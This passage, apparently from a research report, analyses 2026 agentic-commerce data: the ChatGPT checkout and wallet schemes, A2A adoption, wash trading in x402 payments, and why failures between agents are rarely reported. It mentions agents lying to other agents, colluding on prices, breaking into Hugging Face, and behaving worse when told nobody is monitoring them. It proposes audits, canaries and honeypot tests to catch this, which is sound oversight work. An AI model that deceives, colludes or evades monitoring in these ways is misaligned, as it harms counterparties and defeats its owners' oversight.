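Few people used Instant Checkout. Walmart found that shoppers were three times less likely to buy inside ChatGPT than when they clicked through to its website, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*. A Walmart executive thought customers feared getting five boxes from five separate orders. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, and that OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually. Retailers also disliked the 4% fee, according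 to The Next Web.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that shops would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products (*Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, 2026). By then, Target, Best Buy and several other large retailers had connected to ACP for product discovery.

The reported problems with ChatGPT's prominent attempt to let agents buy from many companies were low demand and awkward technology. It led to too few purchases for the lack of reported conflict to mean much. ChatGPT was also dealing with the shops' ordinary order systems, which could accept or decline an order but couldn't negotiate.

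#### Where the schemes stood in late 2026

OpenAI tried again on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The wallet was at first available only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, through OpenAI's personal agent service, Dots. Before every purchase, the user must review the items and the total and pass a security check (The Paypers, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*). OpenAI expects to later let users approve purchases in advance, within limits such as a budget or a time period.

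This approval step makes it hard for the agent to make a bad deal unnoticed, at least if the user knows what the item should cost. It would help much less against a hidden price agreement, because the user would see the same total as everybody else.

Visa was still mostly helping companies prepare. In June it had announced its own partnership with OpenAI, which Visa (2026) presented as a way to make agent purchases secure and widely available. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined a programme for testing agent payments, followed by more than 140 participants on the sellers' side. These figures measure sign-ups rather than purchases.

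The most direct evidence of volume comes from Mastercard, whose managers said on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that agent purchases were growing every week but were not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard sells these services and had reason to report large volumes, so its modest assessment is fairly credible. It supports the idea that N was still small, though it covers only card payments and excludes, for example, contracts that agents negotiate and companies later pay by bank transfer.

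### Support announced, shipped and used

More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to Ghumare, but that figure may include organisations that don't yet have a product that uses it.

At the end of 2025, six of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index supported A2A. All six were platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and none of the 17 chat and browser agents supported it. Twenty of the 30 supported MCP, so companies had done much more to connect agents to tools than to each other.

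Two different products picked at random from the index would both have supported A2A only about 3% of the time. The figure is probably higher now, because the count was made before version 1.0. The count relied on public documentation, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test whether the connections worked.

Two products that support A2A may still fail to connect. Ghumare warns that an agent that uses only version 0.3 gets an error when it contacts one that accepts only version 1.0. Both owners want the connection to work, so this is miscoordination, much like the case of the two agents that picked different data formats. The developer can fix it by making the newer agent accept both versions. The software kits also switched to version 1.0 at different times. The JavaScript kit reached it in July 2026, four months after the protocol itself.

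Use of A2A between independent companies is harder to establish. A business could build ten agents on one of the six platforms and connect them all through A2A without contacting another company. Those agents would share a principal, even though the protocol is meant to connect agents that don't. In the index, eight of the 13 business platforms had agents that worked by updating customer records, which suggests a focus on the company's own data. A useful count would cover only A2A tasks between agents with different owners, and would separate tasks that involve settling a price or other terms from simple requests for information.

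#### Live payments between companies

Visa and the payments company Billtrust ran a live pilot of payments between companies, in which AI agents paid invoices from start to finish through suppliers' websites. Worldline, a European payment processor, completed live agent payments in several countries in the summer of 2026. The Paypers describes both projects in its article on Visa's programme.

The Billtrust agents had little reason for conflict. Each agent dealt with a supplier's website, and the invoices had already been approved, so the companies had settled the price and the agents had no reason to bargain. An agent could still pay the wrong amount or pay twice.

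Pactum's procurement agents, which negotiate terms with people at Walmart's suppliers, are more relevant. The two sides have opposed interests and real money at stake, so these negotiations are closer to a mixed-motive ecosystem than the invoice pilot is. If suppliers started to use their own agents, agents would be negotiating with each other, even if Walmart changed nothing.

The problems companies report with agent payments are mostly about access. Some websites block agents by accident, and fraud filters may decline an agent's legitimate purchase, as The Paypers notes in its article on ChatGPT Wallet. The sale then fails even though both the buyer and the shop wanted it. There was no cheating or conflict between agents, but the shop may record the lost sale as prevented fraud.

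Other companies keep agents out. Amazon had blocked AI apps such as ChatGPT from using its product data, according to The Decoder. Staufer and colleagues note that Amazon also threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued more generally that an assistant that fetches pages for a user works just like a human assistant.

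This was a real conflict of interest over an agent, and it became public because a large company noticed the agent and objected. It also suggests a cause of low exposure unrelated to shared ownership. If companies turn away other people's agents, those agents can't bargain or collude with the companies' own. A2A and the payment schemes are largely meant to remove such barriers, so they could raise N even if companies didn't change how they run their internal agents.

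## How much independent trade the x402 payment records show

Card companies publish very little about what agents buy, but payments made through x402, the protocol for payments between programs, are recorded on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. By mid-2026 these ledgers held well over 100 million x402 payments, most of which seem to have stayed within a single group of linked wallets. If every payment had been between agents with different owners, N, the number of encounters between agents with opposed interests, would already be enormous.

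### How a payment works

The protocol takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, revived it in May 2025. The buyer usually pays in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. In an example from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, the price is 0.001 USDC, or a tenth of a cent. The documentation from Coinbase gives this order of events:

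1. The buyer's program asks a server for something, such as a set of search results.
2. The server replies that it requires payment and states the price, the recipient and the payment options it accepts.
3. The buyer's program signs an authorisation for the transfer and sends its request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server asks an intermediary, the facilitator, to check the authorisation.
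5. The server does the work.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, or "gas".
7. The server sends the results.

Card payments also separate the check from the transfer, but a card customer can dispute a charge afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that an x402 payment is effectively irreversible once it has settled.

Cards are too expensive for purchases this small. At a typical online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about 30 times the price. With x402, the facilitator covers the gas, so for a long time a buyer could make a million payments at almost no cost beyond the money transferred. The low cost also makes it very easy to inflate the number of payments.

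### Testing whether the money reaches anyone else

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the x402 payment records. It counts 136,708,672 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

Counting x402 payments required a judgement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that on the blockchain they look like any other USDC transfer that uses a signed authorisation. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only the transfers submitted by 30 listed facilitators. This rule excluded 2.5% of the authorised transfers but 94% of their value.

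They then had to separate real trade from payments made to inflate the figures. The usual signs of fake trading are little help here, because genuine agents can show them too. A program that pays a tenth of a cent thousands of times a day, at all hours, might be a script inflating the figures or a genuine agent buying data. Wallets funded from one account may all belong to a company that runs many agents.

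Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money left a linked group of wallets. Suppose someone puts $1 into each of 100 wallets. Each wallet makes 1,000 payments of a tenth of a cent to a seller in the same group, which sends everything back to the original funder. The blockchain shows 100,000 purchases worth $100 in total, but no money has gone to anyone outside the group.

To find such groups, they linked wallets that had the same funder, if that funder supplied hardly any other wallets. They also linked wallets whose addresses shared an ending too unusual to be a coincidence. They did not link two wallets just because both had received money from a large exchange, since an exchange has many unrelated customers.

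| Group | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal | Buyer and seller belong to one linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | The payment went outside any group that the study could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% | 63 cents |

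The shares by count and by value differ because the payments vary so much in size. Payments within linked groups were numerous but tiny. Self-payments could be larger because the payer got the money straight back. A wallet that holds $1,000 can pay itself that amount 1,000 times, adding $1 million to the recorded value without any trade. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million self-payments in total, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

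The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. Its 337 funded wallets made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet, almost a quarter of all payments in the study, and paid no outside sellers. The central wallet received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the group's funder, leaving $6,917.

Internal payments aren't necessarily fake. A company might hold money for many customers and use payments between its own wallets to track what they owe. Ling and colleagues argue only that such payments can't count as independent trade, just as a payment processor's internal bookkeeping doesn't count as sales. They make no claim about lnpay's intentions or its business outside the blockchain.

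Some of the links between wallets could also be wrong. If every group supported by only one kind of evidence turned out to be unconnected wallets, fictitious and internal payments together would still make up 72% of the total, down from 85%.

### Between $188,000 and $20.3 million

Subtracting the fictitious payments leaves $20.3 million as the upper limit on independent trade. This limit is generous because it assumes that every internal payment might have real trade behind it. Payments that went outside any identified group totaled $12.8 million.

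Most of that $12.8 million went to wallets that Ling and colleagues could not identify. Some may belong to private services and others to the payer. By their lower figure, only $187,861, or about $670 a day, went to sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The agents of 69 Anthropic employees traded nearly as much, about $570 a day, in their one-week office market.

The lower figure is less certain than the upper one. It could be too low because it leaves out services that aren't in the catalogue, or too high because a buyer and a seller with no visible link may still have the same owner. The upper figure is about 108 times the lower one, and blockchain data can't narrow the range.

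Ling and colleagues also examined the unattributed payments by training models on the judgements of seven people, who assessed a sample of wallets by their behaviour. The models classed 88% of the 457,400 paying wallets in this group as behaving like manufactured ones. This suggests that the true amount is well below $12.8 million, but the 88% is a share of wallets rather than money, so it doesn't show how far below. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may also have mistaken ordinary agents for scripts.

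The catalogue was much less active than its size suggested. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 recipients, and only 249 of them had ever earned at least $10. Two addresses accounted for more than three quarters of the offers.

People had a reason to inflate the number of payments, because public websites rank x402 services by it and some cryptocurrency tokens are promoted by citing that activity. Facilitators paid the gas for all 136.7 million payments, which came to roughly $356,000, or about a quarter of a cent each. When the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, the number of payments began its longest steep fall. Some of the large groups were shutting down in the same weeks, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

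### A second count, with a different method

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11,641,544 payments on Base worth $639,049 over 30 days, using data they collected on 3 August. The average payment was

$639,049 / 11,641,544 ≈ $0.055, or 5.5 cents.

The average in the longer study was 32 cents. Part of the gap arises because the 30 days came long after the large self-payments of November. The two studies also used different lists of facilitators. Jin and colleagues included 21 with 105 addresses, while Ling and colleagues included 30 with 129.

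A more important difference is that Jin and colleagues did not remove self-payments or group linked wallets. They checked carefully that each transfer had happened, but not whether the two sides were independent. They describe an active payment market with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, but these are numbers of wallets, and one person can create thousands. Ling and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with about four paying wallets for every receiving one. The market may have changed, but we can't tell much from either ratio about how many people or companies were trading.

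The share of July payments that went outside a linked group could have been much higher or lower than the 15% implied by the earlier percentages, because the big operators start and stop.

Companies have made their own estimates. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on data from the analytics company Artemis, removes payments that look like tests or fake trading. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, removes self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

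| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026, before sorting | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5.5 cents |
| Visa | Several blockchains, May 2025 to April 2026, after filtering | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
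| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026, before filtering | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

Hodge's filters removed about half the value and left $25.6 million. The choice of filter can matter even more over a short period. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million as reported, $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after a filter for fake trading. a16z crypto invests in this industry, so it had little reason to choose a low number.

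The averages also overstate the typical purchase, because a few large payments pull them up. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the analytics company Chainalysis found that 87% of x402 payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents.

Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of 17 August, up from under a million a week in March. The August transfers were worth $367,950 in total, or about 4 cents each. Without a check for linked wallets, we can't tell whether the growth came from new customers or from one operator running another script.

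### How many encounters the payments represent

If one buyer pays one seller a million times at the same price, only two principals are involved, and they have settled their terms once. Ling and colleagues recorded 136.7 million payments between 718,668 pairs of wallets, an average of 190 payments per pair. The number of pairs is a better starting point for N than the number of payments, but it is still much too high because many of those pairs had a single owner.

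Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator and found that just three operators accounted for more than half the payments. Without that grouping, it takes the 112 busiest paying wallets to pass the halfway mark.

Payments can grow even as the number of users falls. Between October and December 2025, the number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920 a month.

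The records also show little sign of buyers choosing between sellers. Among the 40 busiest recipients, a typical pair had no paying wallets in common. A company that buys all its data from one supplier would produce the same pattern, so this is not evidence of fake trade. But it suggests that few sellers were competing for the same customers through x402, and so had less reason to fix prices.

### Fixed prices leave little to bargain over

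Most of the independent purchases in the records are simple. Model inference (running a language model to answer a request) is the largest category in the Chainalysis figures, followed by data and search. Firecrawl, a service that collects text from web pages, charges one cent per query, according to a16z crypto. The standard exchange has no step for a counter-offer, so the buyer's program either pays the price set by the server or goes elsewhere.

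Haggling would rarely be worth the trouble anyway. FintecDaily estimates that a single answer from a language model can cost about 2 cents. An agent that spent that much on one message and cut the price of a query from 1 cent to 0.8 cents would need ten queries to recover the cost. A heavy buyer might still gain. The average buyer in the data of Jin and colleagues makes 689 payments a month, and the same discount on each would save $1.38 a month.

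Fixed prices don't prevent missed deals, though. In the earlier sealed-offer game, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c each fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller now simply posts a price p. It sells with probability 1 − p and earns p − c each time, so its expected profit is

(p − c)(1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + c)/2.

At that price the seller makes a sale with probability (1 − c)/2, which averages 1/4 over all possible costs. A sale would benefit both sides half the time, so the fixed price loses half the worthwhile deals, slightly more than the 7 in 16 lost with sealed offers. Competition between sellers would lower the price and save some of these deals. The rest would not appear on the blockchain, just as lost deals do not appear in AP2's records.

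x402 does have a pricing option with more room for dispute. The buyer authorises a maximum, and the seller charges for what the buyer actually used. A dishonest seller could exaggerate the usage, much as a garage might bill for extra hours. Hardly anyone was exposed to this on Base. The 11 addresses that advertised the option had earned at most $1,041 between them, and that includes their fixed-price sales.

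These records support the exposure explanation's claim that N is small. There was little independent trade on this system, and in most of it the two sides had nothing to negotiate. The usual reason given for a small N is that companies keep their agents busy with internal work instead of trade, but companies were not doing that here.

### What the records cannot show

Blockchain records don't show whether an AI agent made a payment. Circle, which issues USDC, says in its documentation that the buyer can be an agent, an app that a person operates or any other program. A simple script that runs every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decided to buy something.

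Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share from how wallets behaved. The looser test counted wallets that made small payments of varying size. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Depending on the test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the filtered value passed, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. Both tests exclude an agent that keeps paying one service the same price, so they may miss many agents.

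As with AP2, the seller may be ordinary software, so a payment can involve an AI buyer and two independent principals without being an interaction between two AI agents.

The blockchain also can't show whether the seller delivered anything. If a server takes a cent and returns an empty page, the payment looks the same as one for a successful purchase.

Some payments never appear individually on the blockchain. Circle offers a service that collects many small payments and settles only the net amounts. If one company owes another 3 cents and is owed 2 cents in return, the blockchain may show a 1-cent payment or no separate payment. As such services grow, the public count of payments could fall even as trade rises.

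Card-based systems are the largest gap in the records. Visa distinguishes payments between programs, which are usually well under a dollar, from purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight. It says cards suit most of these purchases but doesn't report how many are made by card. One $400 flight is worth about as much as 7,300 average payments in the month that Jin and colleagues measured, and its buyer has far more reason to negotiate. Public data on the newer payment protocol from Stripe and Tempo is also incomplete, because the analytics company Dune's dataset covers only the part that settles on a blockchain.

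## Why conflicts between owners' agents can go unnoticed

Complete records of card payments would show how often agents buy things, but not how often one agent cheats another or misses a deal that both owners wanted. The public learns of such failures only if somebody notices the loss, works out its cause and reports it. The scarcity of reports could therefore mean that failures are rare, or that most are never noticed, explained or reported.

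### From a failure to a public report

Suppose a furniture shop's agent hires a van from a haulier's agent. The haulier's agent falsely claims that another customer is about to take the last van, and the shop's agent agrees to pay $300 instead of $250. The public hears about this only if all of the following happen:

1. Agents of different principals interact.
2. Their interests clash. The shop wants a low price and the haulier a high one.
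3. Someone loses. The shop pays $50 too much.
4. Someone notices. A person at the shop realises that $300 was a bad price.
5. Someone traces the loss. They connect the extra $50 to the false claim, and not to fuel costs or a busy week.
6. Someone discloses it. The shop, the haulier or an investigator makes the story public.

In the formula N × p × r, the first two steps determine N, the third depends on p, and the last three make up r. If the last three were independent and each happened one time in five, r would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the public would hear of one failure in 125. But they are not independent, because a shop that loses $50,000 will look harder for the cause than one that loses $50, and will probably complain more loudly. So r can be close to 1 for some failures and close to 0 for others.

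### Losses that nobody sees

The overcharged shop has an invoice showing what it paid. But suppose the shop would have paid $280 and the haulier would have accepted $260, and the shop's agent left because the haulier's agent held out for $300. Neither owner would have known that they had missed a deal acceptable to both.

People often miss deals that would benefit both sides. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2014) studied negotiations over used cars at US wholesale auctions and found that 17% to 24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade although both sides could have gained, losing 12% to 23% of the available benefit. An outsider can't easily tell these failures from cases where the car was worth more to the seller than to the buyer. According to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, nearly all academic studies of real bargaining have assumed that people never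 miss a worthwhile deal.

The lack of reported bargaining failures is almost no evidence that agents bargain well. Car dealers miss about a fifth of their worthwhile deals with each other, and nobody files an incident report when two of them fail to agree. If agents missed as many, there would probably be no reports about them either.

People can also lose out in a completed deal without noticing, as some people with weaker agents did in Anthropic's office market. A loss is even harder to notice when it is spread across many people. A price agreement that adds 50 cents to something a million people buy costs them $500,000 in total, but no customer has a good reason to spend an hour investigating 50 cents. Researchers needed a statistical study to find the rise in petrol margins in Germany.

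Reid and colleagues point out that a company can monitor all its own agents and still miss a pattern that involves other companies' agents. For example, a seller may see only that its agent matched a rival's price, which is normal. Comparing all the sellers over several months would show that none of them ever undercut another. Reid and colleagues argue this from how such markets work and don't measure how often it happens.

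Some owners can't closely monitor even their own agent. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products in their index offered no usage monitoring or only warned users who had reached their usage limit. Some of these 12 may have had undocumented monitoring or added it since 2025.

### Agents that look like ordinary visitors

If the shop's agent had booked the van through the haulier's website, the haulier might have thought it was dealing with a person. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) compare agents with ships, which broadcast their position and ownership. They call most agents "virtually invisible" and want them to have unique IDs. They don't count how many agents are invisible in this way, but other researchers have gathered some evidence.

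Only seven of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Just one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could confirm where they came from.

Websites can try to recognise agents by their behaviour instead. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on a test website, where the agents booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a web security company, caught one of the seven. A program the researchers trained on visitors' typing, scrolling and mouse movements caught all seven. But it was trained on those same seven agents, so it might miss a new one or one that imitates human typing.

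Identifying an agent's type, even perfectly, wouldn't reveal whom it acts for. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, told six types of web agent apart with 100% accuracy on their own test site. But if 10,000 people use the same type of agent, a haulier dealing with one of those agents still can't tell which of them is the customer.

A system called Web Bot Auth lets a website check a visitor's signature against a registered key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script could use an agent's registered identity, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved. Counting signed visits could therefore overstate how often agents meet.

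*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring agents to identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they use. Where a person would be entitled to browse anonymously, the agent could show that someone had authorised it without naming them. This would protect privacy and make agents easier to count, but an investigator would still need a way to learn the principal's name after a serious failure.

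The problem is smaller when two companies' agents connect through A2A, since each can require the other to log in. Each company then knows whose agent it dealt with, but the two may still disagree about what happened.

### Records split between companies

Each company normally logs only its own agent's work. Reid and colleagues call it a "broken attribution chain" when nobody can join the two companies' records. The shop's log might contain the claim about the last van, but only the haulier's records show how many vans were free.

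Even when two companies have identical records, they sometimes can't tell miscoordination from cheating. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for "18" of a coffee product, due on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier means 18 crates on 3 July. The agents have miscoordinated, but when the wrong delivery arrives, each company can produce a log in which its own agent did nothing wrong, and each may suspect the other of cheating.

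In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured how much better records could help identify the culprit when an agent misbehaves. They simulated business tasks in which one participant misused an ordinary feature of the protocol connecting the agents, for example by exaggerating its abilities so that a payments agent would rely on it for approvals. They then asked an AI model to name the culprit, first from the protocol's normal logs and then from fuller records that linked the choice of each agent to the messages it sent, the agent that used them and the final result.

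The scores below combine the share of blamed agents that were guilty with the share of guilty agents that the model blamed. A score of 100% means the model blamed every guilty agent and no others.

| Protocol | Score with normal logs | Score with linked records |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

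The Bot Coordination Service did best with normal logs because a central coordinator handles all its messages. The Agent Network Protocol recorded who logged in and whether a request succeeded, but not which agent later relied on the answer.

The linked records came from researchers who controlled every agent. In a real dispute, the shop would hold some of the links and the haulier the rest, so 95.5% is closer to what companies could achieve if they pooled all their records. Every simulated case also had a known culprit and no collusion, whereas a missed deal may have no culprit and a cartel has several.

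Complete logs don't always show what caused a failure, even within one system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts mark what went wrong. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models would probably do better, but the agent that displays an error is often not the one that caused it, and that would be just as true in logs from two companies.

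#### Finding the account behind an agent

The company that supplies an agent's language model often has evidence that the victim lacks. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that a victim sees what an agent did but not whose account it used, while the model supplier can see the account but not the harm, so neither can connect the two alone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. The companies made the connection only when they brought their separate investigations together.

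Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker, or "canary". If an unknown agent keeps sending a shop abusive refund requests, the shop could include an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in its reply. The agent passes the reply to its language model, and the model supplier can search its logs for that code within a few minutes of the reply. The method worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. A dishonest owner could strip out unusual codes, so they also tested markers based on the meaning of a message, which are harder to remove without making the agent worse at its task.

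This method can't help with an agent whose owner runs the language model on their own computers. It also requires a victim who knows that something is wrong and is still in contact with the agent. It can therefore help someone who is being harassed or attacked, but not someone whose deal ended last month at a slightly high price.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining companies' records, but they expect this to become too slow as the number of agents grows. If so, investigators will concentrate on the worst cases and leave the small ones unexplained. The share of failures that become public could then fall even while the number of reports rises.

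### Reasons to stay silent

Even if the shop discovers that the haulier's agent lied, it might prefer a quiet refund to a public complaint, because it still needs vans and doesn't want other suppliers to know that its agent is easy to fool. The haulier has even less reason to disclose the lie. Reid and colleagues note that the companies holding evidence of collusion are usually the ones that profit from the collusion.

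These motives are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how often failures between agents are kept secret because of them. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 products had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Some developers may not have run the tests, so these gaps don't show that they are hiding failures. OpenAI's delay in explaining its agents' message boards is a clearer case of silence, although those agents all had one owner.

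Human cartels offer a rough comparison. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) estimates that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms that take part in cartels. Officials actively look for these illegal agreements, so it would be optimistic to assume that a larger share of quiet price agreements between agents becomes public. But agents may write down their reasoning, which human managers seldom do when they fix prices, and investigators might catch more if they could read those records.

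### What an absence of reports can rule out

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to agents, and the answers can be turned into a number.

Suppose someone observes n interactions and would notice every failure. If each interaction independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if no failures appear, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

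Now suppose the observer would notice only a share d of the failures. Each interaction then produces a noticed failure with probability pd, so the rule limits pd instead of p:

pd ≤ 3/n, which gives p ≤ 3/(nd).

For 10,000 interactions with no known failures, the limit depends heavily on d:

| Share of failures noticed (d) | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.15% |
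| 1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | None, because the formula gives 300% |

With d at 1%, even if as many as 300 of the 10,000 interactions had failed, it would not be very surprising that nobody noticed any of the failures. The true number could still be zero, but we can't conclude that from the fact that nobody noticed a failure.

*Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had no burglary, burglary is probably rare. But if only 10% answer, and all of them report no burglary, the other 90% could have had any number.

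The rule also assumes that interactions are independent, which can easily be false for agents. Suppose the 10,000 interactions involve only 100 pairs of agents, and each pair either always clashes or never does. That gives only 100 independent observations, so even with perfect detection, up to 3% of such pairs could clash. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which could reduce the number of independent observations further.

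For public reports about deployed agents, d is the same as r, and nobody knows its value or has a reliable figure for n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Most public reports of agent failures are also voluntary.

### Two ways to get ten reports

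The exposure explanation and the under-reporting explanation can predict exactly the same number of reports. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Few encounters, good detection | Many encounters, poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters between agents with opposed interests per year (N) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that an encounter fails (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Failures per year | 20 | 20,000 |
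| Share of failures that become public (r) | 50% | 0.05% |
| Reports per year | 10 | 10 |

Newspapers would report ten failures a year in either case, but those ten would be half of all failures in the first case and ten of 20,000 in the second. The second case assumes a million encounters a year, which is only about 2,700 a day worldwide, so it doesn't require agents to do most of the trading.

The payment evidence suggests that N is small, at least for purchases through x402 and cards in 2026, but it provides much less information about r. Ten reports a year could also result from encounters that are common but usually go well.

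### Harm too large to miss

Some seriously harmful failures would come out whatever companies wanted. Investors saw the Flash Crash as it happened, and Hugging Face detected the break-in from its own systems. If rival companies' agents were regularly shutting down each other's websites or emptying each other's bank accounts, customers and banks would notice.

The absence of reports is good evidence that dramatic conflicts between different companies' agents are rare. If 90% of such conflicts became public, 10,000 encounters without a report would put the upper limit on their rate at about 0.033%, almost as low as with perfect detection. Under-reporting is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of reports. Either few agents from different companies meet with enough at stake and enough power to do damage, or they seldom use that power.

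Conflicts between owners' agents can go unnoticed when people see the damage but not the cause. If two agents fight over a shared server and the website goes down, the company may report an outage and blame a software fault. Anthropic recognised a fight among its mathematics agents because it was monitoring what they wrote.

The reply doesn't work at all for small losses spread over many people, or for missed deals, even valuable ones. These are also the failures that agents could cause most often without breaking a rule or disobeying their instructions.

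### Evidence that would separate the explanations

#### Both sides' records

To find missed deals, an auditor needs both agents' limits. Larsen had to estimate what each car was worth to the buyer and the seller. This could be much easier with agents, because an owner often writes the limit into the agent's instructions. An auditor who read that the shop would pay $280 and the haulier would accept $260 would know that the agents had missed a deal. But owners may set a limit below the most they would pay, so the auditor would still miss some deals.

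Companies won't want rivals or customers to see these limits, so they would have to trust the auditor to keep them secret. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its own agents' records and add them to a shared log that nobody can secretly change. A signature stops a company from quietly replacing a record after a dispute begins, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

#### Random audits compared with public reports

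An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen encounters would find about 20 failures in either column of the invented example, because p is 2% in both. To tell the columns apart, the auditor should also check how many of those failures were already public, which would be about ten in the first column and almost certainly none in the second. Counting all encounters would then give N.

Improving detection is another way to test which case holds. In the first case, perfect detection could only raise the number of reports from 10 to 20. In the second, raising r from 0.05% to 1% would increase reports from 10 to 200 with no additional failures.

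Audits could mislead if agents behave better when they expect someone to check. Reid and colleagues recommend "honeypot" tests, in which testers tell an agent in some runs that someone is monitoring it and in others that nobody is, and keep everything else the same. If the agent lies more often when told that nobody is monitoring it, an audit it knows about will underestimate p.

#### Two independent searches

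*A Tip of the Iceberg?* uses capture–recapture, a technique from ecology. In its simplest form, biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch to estimate the whole population. The same method can estimate how many failures nobody has found.

Suppose a marketplace's software flags 40 deceptive sales in a year, and customers report 30, including six that the software flagged. Customers therefore reported 15% of the flagged sales. If they report unflagged deceptive sales at the same rate, their 30 reports are 15% of the total, so there were about 200 deceptive sales. The software and customers together found 64 (40 + 30 − 6), so both missed about 136.

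The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same obvious lies, since that makes the overlap larger. It also leaves out any type of failure that one of the methods can never catch, such as missed deals that customers don't complain about because they never knew about them.

#### Planted failures

The most direct way to measure detection is to create failures on purpose. With its users' consent, a marketplace could run 200 sales in which a test agent lies to the buyer's agent, count how many buyers notice, and refund them all later. If two noticed, the detection rate would be about 1%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. If none did, the upper limit would be 1.5% by the rule of three.

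This test would measure whether buyers notice a lie, but not whether a company would admit to a real one. Buyers who had agreed to the test might also be more alert than usual, so the true detection rate could be lower than the measured one.

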